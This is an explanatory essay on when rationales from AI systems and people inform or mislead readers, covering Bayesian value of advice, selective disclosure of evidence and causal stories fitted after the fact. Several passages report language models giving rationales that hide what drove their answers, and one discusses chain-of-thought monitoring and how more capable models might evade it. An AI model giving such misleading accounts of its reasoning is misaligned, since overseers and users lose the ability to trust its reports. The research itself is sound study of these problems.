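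The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular rationale can still mislead an ideal reader. When he follows an honest "clear" note instead of his own signal, he replaces a wrong answer with a right one in 18 per cent of cases and a right answer with a wrong one in 8 per cent. The proof also assumes that reading takes no time or effort and that he chooses by his own probabilities, which may be mistaken. When every writer claims a clear result, the naive reader expects to be right 90 per cent of the time by following the notes, but his accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent.

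Harm to a single reader therefore requires a misreading. Amin and colleagues express this as an identity for advice from AI systems:

realized gain = marginal value of the advice − penalty for misusing it

The marginal value is what an ideal reader would gain, so it is never negative. The identity holds for scoring rules such as squared error, where the penalty measures the average distance between the reader's judgement and the ideal one. The accuracies in the example can be broken down the same way. At q = 0.75 the notes don't improve an ideal reader's accuracy, and misreading them lowers the naive reader's by 2.5 points. Below q = 0.5 the naive reader overrates the "clear" notes but makes the same choices as the Bayesian reader, so his accuracy does not suffer. If he had to state a probability, his mistake would worsen his score even if bluffing were rare. Amin and colleagues warn that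 the marginal value and the penalty are linked, since advice with a higher marginal value can also be easier to misuse.

### Explanations of evidence the reader already has

In the example, the writer has seen something that the reader has not. With many explanations of machine predictions, the reader has the same evidence as the machine. A program that predicts heart trouble from a chest X-ray may come with a heatmap of the regions that influenced its prediction, and the doctor reading the heatmap also has the X-ray. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a framework for judging such explanations by the decisions they improve. It compares people with an ideal agent who knows exactly how the features of a case, the prediction and the true state are related, and then defines three values.

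The *theoretic value* is how much better the ideal agent scores when it sees the features of each case than when it knows only the base rates. This is the most that better use of the features could add, and it is the same for every explanation. The *human-complementary value* is how much better the ideal agent scores with the features than with only the decisions that people made unaided, so it leaves out whatever those decisions already capture. The *behavioural value* is the change in people's actual scores when they are given the explanation, measured in a randomized experiment, and it can be negative.

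Their Proposition 1 states that, for an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction, an explanation computed from them adds nothing:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

where R is the agent's expected score. The proof rests on Blackwell's result. Once the features and the prediction are fixed, so is the explanation, and it would be the same whatever the true state. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs.

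Explanations can still help people under this proposition. Guo and colleagues conclude from it that anyone who offers such an explanation must be assuming that people don't extract all the information in the features. A heatmap may make a pattern easier to find, or help a doctor judge whether the prediction is right in this case. Someone with no prior idea of how features or predictions relate to the disease couldn't use the heatmap in either way, and would learn only from an explanation that gave direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

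To test the framework, Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on spotting fake hotel reviews and one on judging whether product reviews were positive. People were poor at spotting fakes unaided, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. For the product reviews, the explanations added little information to what people's own decisions already captured, and the measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. The researchers say the framework would have predicted this poor result, although they applied it after the results were known. One of the explanations for hotel reviews highlighted words at random, yet accuracy was still 7 points higher with it than without it. Random highlighting carries no information about whether a review is fake, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation was informative.

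Proposition 1 no longer applies when the explanation depends on evidence that the reader lacks. An honest note of "clear" raises the reader's odds that the recommendation is right from 3:1 to 9:1, but a reader who had already seen the test result would learn nothing from the note.

A language model and its reader often see the same exam question, but the model may still have private evidence in what it learned from its training data. A rationale can pass some of this evidence on to a Bayesian reader who knows little medicine. The ideal agent in Proposition 1 would have nothing to learn from the patterns in that data, because it already knows how every combination of symptoms relates to every disease.

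These quantities are hard to estimate from real text because almost every rationale is unique, and a rationale that appears only once in the data seems to predict the state perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar texts and check the result on held-out cases. *REV* (2022) uses language models to estimate how much a rationale helps to predict an answer, then subtracts the contribution of a vacuous rationale that merely restates the question and the answer. *RORA* (2024) notes that without such a correction, a bad rationale can score very highly just by repeating the answer. Conditioning on the action serves the same purpose in the definition of marginal information. However, *REV* and *RORA* measure support for a given answer, so a rationale with new and relevant arguments for a wrong answer could still score well.

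### A net test for experiments

Researchers can test whether explanations help without measuring information in bits. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recommend having people answer a question, see the advice and then answer again. The informative cases are those where the advice differs from the first answer, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

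Take the conflicts in which one side is right, and let s be the share of them in which the writer is right. If the reader ends up with one of the two answers, his accuracy in these conflicts is

s × (adoption rate when the writer is right) + (1 − s) × (1 − adoption rate when the writer is wrong)

An explanation can change both adoption rates. It helps if

s × (rise in adoption of right answers) > (1 − s) × (rise in adoption of wrong answers)

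In the example, the writer alone is right in 15 per cent of all cases and the reader alone in 20 per cent, so s is 15/35, or about 0.43. Without notes, the reader adopts none of her conflicting answers. With honest notes, he adopts 60 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so the left side is 25.7 points and the right side 11.4. Multiplying the difference of 14.3 points by the 35 per cent of cases that are conflicts gives the 5 points of decision value found earlier. If every weak-signal writer bluffs, the naive reader adopts all her conflicting answers, the sides become 42.9 and 57.1, and he loses 5 points overall.

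An explanation can pass this test without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that accuracy can rise just because people follow more of the advice. If s is 0.8 and an explanation raises the adoption rates for correct and incorrect advice by 10 points each, accuracy in conflicts rises by 6 points. Telling people that the adviser is usually right might have had the same effect. If s were 0.3, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 4 points. Researchers therefore need to report the two adoption rates separately, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does for AI advice.

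Results may also not carry over to settings where s is different. Experimenters often choose how many of the adviser's answers are wrong, and recruit people who know more or less about the task than those who would usually read the advice. An explanation that helps novices in the laboratory may harm experts who see the same advice, even if it shifts both adoption rates by the same amount, because the experts are right in more of the conflicts. Asking people for a first answer can also change their behaviour, since they may stick to it. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody records an independent judgement before the advice arrives.

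## Why an unfaithful explanation can still be informative

A rationale composed after the fact is a poor record of how a doctor made a particular decision, but it can still be useful. Another doctor who takes over the patient wants to know which treatment is best, and the rationale can help if good arguments are easier to find for the right treatment. A hospital deciding which patients to send to the first doctor wants to learn how she decides and what she would do in cases she has not seen yet. The rationale can help here too, because the reasons she gives may fit her later choices even if they did not produce this one.

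### Justifications as evidence about the state

Suppose a doctor chooses treatments from habit and is right 70 per cent of the time. Only afterwards does she look for an argument to put in the file. If she finds a strong one, its likelihood ratio is

P(she finds a strong argument | her choice is right) / P(she finds a strong argument | her choice is wrong)

The argument played no part in her choice, yet the ratio is above 1 if right choices are easier to defend.

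How far above 1 depends on how hard she looks. Say that each argument she tries has a 0.3 chance of coming out strong if her choice is right and a 0.1 chance if it is wrong, independently of the others. If she is willing to try n arguments, the ratio is

(1 − 0.7ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With one argument, the ratio is 3. As n grows, 0.7ⁿ and 0.9ⁿ both shrink towards 0, so the ratio falls towards 1, the point at which she can argue equally well for either treatment.

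| Arguments she will try | Likelihood ratio of a strong argument | Chance she is right, given a strong argument | Chance she is right, if she finds none | Marginal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 87.5% | 64.5% | 0.037 bits |
| 5 | 2.03 | 82.6% | 39.9% | 0.125 bits |
| 20 | 1.14 | 72.6% | 1.5% | 0.062 bits |
| 50 | 1.01 | 70.1% | under 0.01% | 0.003 bits |

The marginal information rises before it falls, because the reader has good reason to doubt a doctor who has tried five arguments and found no strong one. Finding none after 50 attempts would almost prove her wrong, but that happens only about three times in 2,000. The rest of the time, the reader sees a strong argument that gives him almost no information. A naive reader who assumes it was the first argument she thought of will be 87.5 per cent sure she is right, however long she searched.

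Fluency has the same effect as persistence. If a writer can make a bad argument look strong, the 0.1 rises towards 0.3 and the ratio moves towards 1, even if she tries only once. GPT-3.5 seems to have been close to this limit when it justified its choice between the two nurses. For other writers and questions, the gap between arguments for right and wrong answers needs to be measured.

Arguments that readers can check for themselves are an exception. Nobody can write a valid proof of a false statement, so a reader who can follow every line can trust a proof even if its writer guessed the result and worked backwards. Few arguments about treatments or job candidates can be checked this way.

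### Learning from one's own rationalizations

Rationalizing may even teach something to the person who does it. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) observes that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do. Natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped these to be useful, even though none of them work by reasoning from beliefs and desires, so they hold information that a person's conscious beliefs may lack. Cushman argues that when people rationalize, they work out which beliefs and desires would have made an action rational, and then adopt them.

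Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant now adopts that belief to explain why it pulled back, it misdescribes its own mind but learns something true about the world. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction" and adds that prior knowledge keeps the fiction plausible. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain it by supposing that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. By Bayes' rule, the first is more probable because animals can't use crossbows.

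A food taboo in Fiji shows how rationalization can both inform and mislead. The taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid them only because of the norm. A mother who rationalizes her behaviour may conclude that the fish are dangerous, and sensibly keep them from her baby and from sick people. But the taboo also covers several related species that are harmless, and her explanation would be just as convincing for those.

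The argument fails if the action carries no information. In one experiment that Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more, although they had not chosen anything. Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes misleads and claims only that it is beneficial on average. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), one of the commentaries published with his article, argues that the fact that rationalization evolved does not establish this average benefit. It adds that the benefit varies by domain and is unlikely to exist in many important ones. That objection seems right for modern professional decisions, where neither evolution nor quick feedback has had much chance to train the habits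 that a writer later justifies.

Other commentators question the premises. Stafford argues in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* that psychologists have overstated the case that people rationalize. In *The rationale of rationalization*, Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction but find it unclear whether Cushman thinks beliefs and desires are real. If they are not, it is hard to say what a faithful report of them would be.

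Even if Cushman is right, the benefit goes mainly to the person giving the explanation. Someone who watches a Fijian mother avoid a fish can infer that it may be dangerous, which Cushman describes as a parallel route to the same belief. The mother's explanation adds to what her action shows only if she knows something more, or if the observer would not have made the inference.

An explanation that misstates why someone made a choice can still help a reader predict her later choices, because people come to believe their rationalizations. In experiments where people choose between two items they value about equally, they later rate the chosen item higher and choose it more often. A stated reason that didn't explain the first choice can therefore come to explain later ones. Some of Cushman's commentators suggest that people rationalize largely because it makes them more predictable, and so more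 attractive as partners.

### Predicting a model's other answers

Researchers can directly measure whether a language model's explanation helps a reader predict the model's behavior, even without knowing what caused the answer it explains. In a *counterfactual prediction test*, a predictor, usually another language model, receives a question, the tested model's answer, and a second version of the question with some details changed. It predicts how the tested model will answer the second version, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

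Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For six of the datasets, the changed question was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. There were 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictor models. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers report a normalized gain:

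normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to about 82 per cent for GPT-5.2, removing 35 per cent of the errors. The overall gain was positive for every model, ranging from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

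Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model. An explanation can do this without reporting what drove the answer. To test whether any sensible explanation would help, they replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain in prediction fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma. The difference was statistically reliable in every family, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But outsiders' explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Outsiders had done similarly well in Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study.

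The gain also depended on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy, and the other three gained 11 to 12. Without explanations, all five predicted a changed answer too often. When the tested model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time, and explanations reduced this to 12 to 20 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 13 per cent for the smallest Gemma, and around 7 per cent for frontier models. Some of these may be hard cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. In one case that does look misleading, a car will kill four men unless it swerves and kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures.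 When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6 per cent. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30 per cent, meaning that predictors did considerably better without its explanations.

For the Qwen models, the researchers also compared the explanation addressed to the user with the chain of thought. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722, yet the explanations were consistently the better guide to the model's other answers. A short explanation written for a reader can therefore be more useful than the chain of thought, regardless of which is closer to the real causes of the answer.

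Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, obtained a much less favourable result with open-ended requests, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model searched the tested model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

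Predictors then had to say whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Across five predictors, accuracy was no higher with the tested models' own explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers next trained the models to explain themselves, using reports from earlier investigations. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, which does not support the idea of special self-knowledge.

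Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference, since the earlier study asked for classifications based on a short list of features. It probably also matters that they chose cases where the behaviour was surprising. If most of an explanation's predictive value comes from general knowledge about how such decisions work, it should be little help in predicting surprising behaviour. In one case, a model had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 for a short story, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb*. The reason given in its chain of thought was that the programme was a big hit. The model picked the programme in 30 of 30 attempts when it was at the top of the list, but in 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom. Like the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right, the model gave a reason that anyone might have guessed, and a reader who relied on it would have expected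 the same choice whatever the order of the list.

### When the model needs the text

A model is less able to leave out what influenced it when it has to write out its reasoning to reach the answer. Most planted-cue tests use hints that name an option, which a model can follow without working anything out. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a study of harder cases, in which METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the text that it was using one. METR also found evidence that such monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

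An explanation can be unfaithful and still reveal how the model reached its answer. If using a clue takes several steps, the intermediate results have to appear in the text, and a monitor can recognize them even if the text presents the answer as the model's own work. This works only for influences that the model cannot act on without writing out steps. A professor's opinion or an applicant's religion can affect an answer without any intermediate steps, and a more capable model may do without text what an earlier one had to write out.

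*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A chain of thought explains an answer only if its steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, no critical cause is missing and the reasoning is sound. The paper still recommends keeping chains of thought for communication and monitoring. It sorts failures into three types and describes what a reader can still conclude from each. Noah Siegel co-wrote both this paper and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

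They call bias-driven rationalization, such as following a hint and arguing for it, "actively misleading" because the text describes a process that did not decide the answer. This judgement applies to the text's account of the model, not to any facts it contains about the question. They cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

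In silent error correction, a model makes a mistake in its working and then continues as if it hadn't. For example, it might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 but later use the correct value, 13, when adding up the sides. Barez and colleagues rate such text as partly useful, since the answer is right even though the working is not. A careful reader can find these errors because the steps contradict each other, whereas exposing a bias takes experiments with altered prompts.

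The remaining type, the latent shortcut, can be invisible in both the text and the answer, so detecting it may require looking inside the model. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined something like a lookup table for sums of that size with a separate calculation, but its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class such text as incomplete but not false, and useful if someone validates it. That seems generous here, because Haiku apparently hadn't used the method described. The explanation still gives readers a sound way to check the sum, but anyone using it to predict which sums Haiku will get wrong would look for mistakes in carrying and might miss errors from the lookup table.

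## Showing only the favourable evidence

A doctor has ten pieces of evidence about a treatment, six for it and four against. She writes a note recommending the treatment and cites two of the six. The note is accurate, and those two items may be what convinced her, but a reader who assumes it is complete will think the case is stronger than it is. Under some conditions she cannot gain by hiding the unfavourable evidence, because readers will assume the worst about anything she leaves out.

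### Why hiding evidence can fail

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as *unraveling*, in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misreport them. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who wants a colleague to rate the treatment she recommends as highly as possible. Suppose she has one test result, which supports the treatment with a strength of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely.

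If no doctor showed her result, the colleague would rate every treatment at the average, 2.5. Doctors with a 3 or a 4 can do better than that, so they show their results. A missing result now means a 1 or a 2, so the colleague lowers his rating for those treatments to 1.5. That gives doctors with a 2 a reason to show theirs. Only doctors with a 1 are left, and they gain nothing by hiding their results, because the colleague can infer that any missing result is a 1.

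Milgrom's proof covers any number of facts. Whatever evidence a writer has, she can always show all of it, so in equilibrium

rating after her actual report ≥ rating if she showed everything

A rational reader's ratings are right on average over all the evidence a writer might have, so readers can overrate some writers only by underrating others. But an underrated writer would show all her evidence, so no writer is underrated and therefore none is overrated. Every writer gets the same rating she would get by showing everything, and she gains nothing by hiding evidence.

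Milgrom points out that this assumes a lot. In effect, it assumes that the buyer can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### What readers of a rationale cannot check

Only some parts of a rationale are easy to check. A colleague can look up a laboratory value, but can't verify the doctor's impression that the patient seemed frail. If test results couldn't be checked either, a doctor whose result was 1 could write 4, and readers would learn nothing from a note reporting a 4.

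The reader must also know that the doctor has a result to show. Suppose that half of all doctors never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. A silent note may come from one of them, and their treatments have an average strength of 2.5. If doctors with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the average strength behind a silent note is about 2.17. That is higher than 2, so those doctors do stay silent, and only doctors with a 3 or a 4 report their results. If just one doctor in ten had skipped the test, the average behind a silent note would be about 1.46, and among those who ran it, only doctors with a 1 would stay silent.

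*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) traces models of why people conceal evidence to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies the same problem, using the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose listeners could not tell what he knew when he testified. A medical file at least shows which tests the doctor ordered, but someone reading a language model's rationale usually has no such list of what the model learned in training.

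*Evidence Games* (2017), by Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry, shows that under fairly natural conditions, a reader who tries to force the evidence out by committing in advance to treat silence harshly does no better than one who responds as well as he can to each report. The example with half the doctors untested shows why. If the colleague rates silence at 2.17, his average squared error from the hidden evidence is about 0.23. If he commits to rating it at 2, doctors with a 2 have no reason to hide their results, but he underrates the many doctors who never ran the test by more than before, and his error rises to 0.25. One of the conditions is that a writer can show all her evidence if she wants to, so the result doesn't cover cases where she has room for only part of it.

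### Two favourable items out of ten

Most rationales are short, and most readers would not want a complete list of the evidence. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k facts when the salesman has more, and shows that there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes that no unreported fact is better than the worst reported one, but he can no longer work out what the unreported facts are.

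How much two favourable items are worth depends on how many the writer had to choose from. Suppose each item favours her claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. She shows two favourable items whenever she has two. If she holds n items, the likelihood ratio of what she shows is

(1 − 0.4ⁿ − n × 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹) / (1 − 0.6ⁿ − n × 0.4 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹)

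The numerator is the probability of having at least two favourable items if the claim is true, and the denominator is the same probability if it is false. The table assumes that the claim is equally likely to be true or false before the reader sees any evidence. The last column also assumes that the reader knows n and that a writer with fewer than two favourable items shows the ones she has.

| Items held | Likelihood ratio of two favourable items | Chance the claim is true | Naive reader's estimate | How often she can show two | Average information in her report |
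|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 69% | 26% | 0.057 bits |
| 5 | 1.38 | 58% | 69% | 79% | 0.073 bits |
| 10 | 1.05 | 51% | 69% | 98% | 0.019 bits |

A naive reader who sees two favourable items multiplies his odds by 2.25, as if the writer had no others. But if she has ten items, she can show two favourable ones in 95 per cent of cases even when her claim is false, so seeing them should barely change his odds. If he could see all ten, six for and four against would give a ratio of 2.25, while four for and six against would give 0.44, but her note looks the same in both cases.

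Readers seldom know n, and guessing an average can mislead them. Suppose a reader thinks the writer is equally likely to have had two items or ten. Writers with ten are far more often able to show two favourable ones, so after seeing two, the reader should put the odds at almost 4 to 1 that the writer had ten. The ratio is then about 1.22, which makes the chance that the claim is true 55 per cent. This is well below 60 per cent, the midpoint between 69 for two items and 51 for ten.

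Having more evidence to choose from can make a report more informative. In the table, the information rises as the number of items goes from two to five, then falls. According to Farina and colleagues, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty showed in 1990 that this can happen when a writer may show one item, either favourable or unfavourable. If a writer had plenty to choose from and still falls short, readers can infer that her case is weak, as with the doctors who searched for a strong argument after choosing a treatment.

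### Readers who take the evidence at face value

Even if a Bayesian reader could infer everything a writer withheld, real readers might not notice that anything was missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold their private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

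Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, replaced the human sender with a computer. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before starting.

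In one task the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 but left out two numbers. It would have shown anything above 100, so each missing number had to be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The best estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. Someone who averages only the visible numbers gets 130. The 74 participants in this condition gave a mean estimate of 119. A control group of 38 people had the same information but saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their mean estimate was 110.

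The mean of 119 combines two different ways of reasoning. Enke scored every estimate on a scale from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for averaging the visible numbers. About half the participants used an identifiable method consistently, and 87 per cent of those scored exactly 0 or exactly 1, so hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. Readers may therefore discount selected evidence partially on average because some discount it fully and others do not discount it at all.

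Most people who ignored the missing numbers seem not to have thought of them. When asked directly, almost 80 per cent of participants correctly worked out what numbers below 100 would average. In another condition, the computer hid half the numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct for, and many people still averaged only the numbers they could see. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the median score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference, in contrast to Jin and colleagues' result.

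Participants also neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to add up. Enke compared a version in which every number was 70 or 130 with one in which the high numbers were awkward values such as 104 and 148. In the tasks he analysed, each hidden number was a 70 in both versions, so correcting for them was equally easy. If this effect of difficulty carries over to written reasons, a rationale with many figures could make readers less likely to ask what is missing.

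### Writers who choose what to show

Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University and assigned each to be a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 per cent of the balls carried the letter A, 25 per cent B, 20 per cent C and 10 per cent D. In the yellow urn the percentages were 10, 20, 25 and 45. The sender saw the colour and some balls drawn from the urn, then showed the receiver a limited number of them. The receiver estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, and senders earned more for higher ones. Everyone knew how many balls the sender saw and how many she could show.

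When senders had room to show every ball, they showed only about two-thirds of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled at least 95 per cent of the space and picked mostly good letters. More than half of all senders did exactly what the theory of selective reporting predicts in at least 80 per cent of the last 15 rounds, the ones the researchers analysed. So a writer with plenty of evidence rarely needs to leave a gap that a reader could notice.

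Receivers partly understood the problem. When a sender had only one ball and showed an A, the odds were 45 to 10 for the red urn, or 82 per cent, and the average answer was 82. When the sender had chosen the A from 50 balls, the average answer fell to 64. It should have fallen to about 50 if all senders showed their best ball, because more than 99 per cent of senders with a yellow urn have at least one A among 50 balls.

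The table shows the correlation between receivers' answers and the colour of the urn. The ideal reader knows how the senders in the experiment actually behaved and responds to their messages correctly.

| Balls the sender could show | Balls she had | Predicted by theory | Ideal reader | Actual receivers | Average overestimate by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 points |
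| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 points |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 points |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 points |

An ideal receiver learns more from the best three of ten balls than from three unselected ones. A sender with ten balls can show three As 90 per cent of the time if the urn is red but only 7 per cent of the time if it is yellow. With 50 balls, the sender can show three As 89 per cent of the time even if the urn is yellow, so the message is nearly worthless. Actual receivers gained little from the more informative messages that ten balls allowed, as the rise from 0.59 to 0.62 was not statistically significant.

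Receivers' answers were too high by similar amounts when a sender withheld evidence and when she selected it. When a sender with no spare balls showed nothing, their answers were 10 to 15 points too high, and when she had picked her best balls from a larger set, they were 5 to 12 points too high. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common. The researchers can explain both errors by assuming that some receivers are naive.

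Senders were also more honest than the theory predicts, especially with 50 balls. A minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, when they often showed their worst ones instead. The researchers call them deception-averse. They made up 17 per cent of senders who could show three of 50 balls, and earned 51 points a round on average, compared with 65 for those who played as predicted. But these senders knew the colour of the urn, so they could tell when their best balls would mislead. A doctor who sincerely believes in her recommendation wouldn't think it deceptive to cite the best evidence for it, so this kind of honesty may offer readers less protection outside the laboratory. Unlike the receivers, readers of ordinary rationales also don't know how much evidence the writer had.

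Writers can disclose more bad news when they have more topics to cover. In the experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They did so because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who disclosed only one of the two, but the receivers did not become more sceptical.

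### Requiring more complete reasons

Requiring writers to fill the available space would do little to reduce selection, because they already fill it. Farina and colleagues estimate that even when senders had one ball and could show it, compulsory disclosure would have left the correlation between colour and answers at 0.32, or raised it to 0.34 if receivers then interpreted the balls correctly on average. Compulsory disclosure stops some senders from hiding bad evidence, but it also forces senders who dislike deceiving to show a misleading A they would have withheld.

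In theory, letting writers show more evidence always helps an ideal reader. With ten balls, showing three instead of one raised the ideal reader's correlation from 0.43 to 0.82 and the actual receivers' from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, it made no significant difference to either. Long rationales also take longer to read. A short tally such as "six for, four against" would avoid this problem, but only if someone can check it. Another option is to tell writers in advance which evidence to report, such as the result of one particular test. This limits their freedom to choose, but it can also discard information, since the ideal reader learned more from the best three of ten balls than from three unselected ones.

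Readers could also question the writer, or have an opponent do so. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which two opposing parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. They find that cross-examination without suitable safeguards makes the court's decisions worse. The cross-examiner also has an interest in the verdict, and wants the court to believe the other side is hiding something.

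## Causal stories fitted after the fact

An investment fund's published record shows that it lagged the market in the first two of the past five years and beat it in the last three. The seller cannot hide the bad years from a buyer who has the same record, but she can tell him that a new manager took over after year two. Although her story neither adds nor hides any results, it may change how he expects the fund to perform next year.

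Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse this kind of persuasion. What they call a model is a rule giving the probability of the data in each possible state. The writer proposes one after seeing the data, and the reader adopts it if

P(data | proposed model) ≥ P(data | default model)

where the default model is the interpretation he would otherwise use. He then applies Bayes' rule as if the adopted model were certain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that he can judge stories but not invent them, and that he ignores the writer's interests and her freedom to choose a story after seeing the data.

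Their example is an entrepreneur with two failed startups followed by three successful ones, and the same arithmetic works for the fund. Suppose the buyer's default is that the fund has one constant chance of success, θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The probability of the record is then

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60

and his forecast of success next year is 4/7, or 57 per cent. If the new manager brought a new θ, drawn independently from the same range, the probability of the record is

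∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

Only the last three years now count, so the forecast is 4/5, or 80 per cent. The record is five times as likely under the story as under the default, so the buyer adopts the story. He would adopt it even if the rate were really constant and someone had told him so.

### Why the good fit proves little

The seller dated the change to year two because the results improved then, and she would have dated it to year three if they had improved after year three. A five-year record allows four possible dates. When nothing has changed, at least one of them still fits the results better than "no change" does in 57 per cent of records. In 30 per cent of records, a better-fitting date also raises the forecast, so the seller can use it in her explanation.

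If the seller had named year two before anyone knew the results, the ratio of 5 would be fair evidence for a change at that date. A buyer who hears the date afterwards should average the likelihood over all four dates, which reduces the ratio to about 2.3. He should also consider how often a fund's success rate changes. The table compares four buyers given the same record. The last one believes that one fund in ten has had a change, with all four dates equally likely.

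| How the buyer treats the story | Chance he gives to a change | Forecast of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 57% |
| Adopts it because it fits better | 100% | 80% |
| Starts with equal odds on this story and the constant rate | 83% | 76% |
| Allows for every date and for how rare changes are | 20% | 61% |

Checking that a new manager arrived after year two would help only partly. The fund may also have changed its software, fees or research team in other years, and the seller can pick whichever event suits the results.

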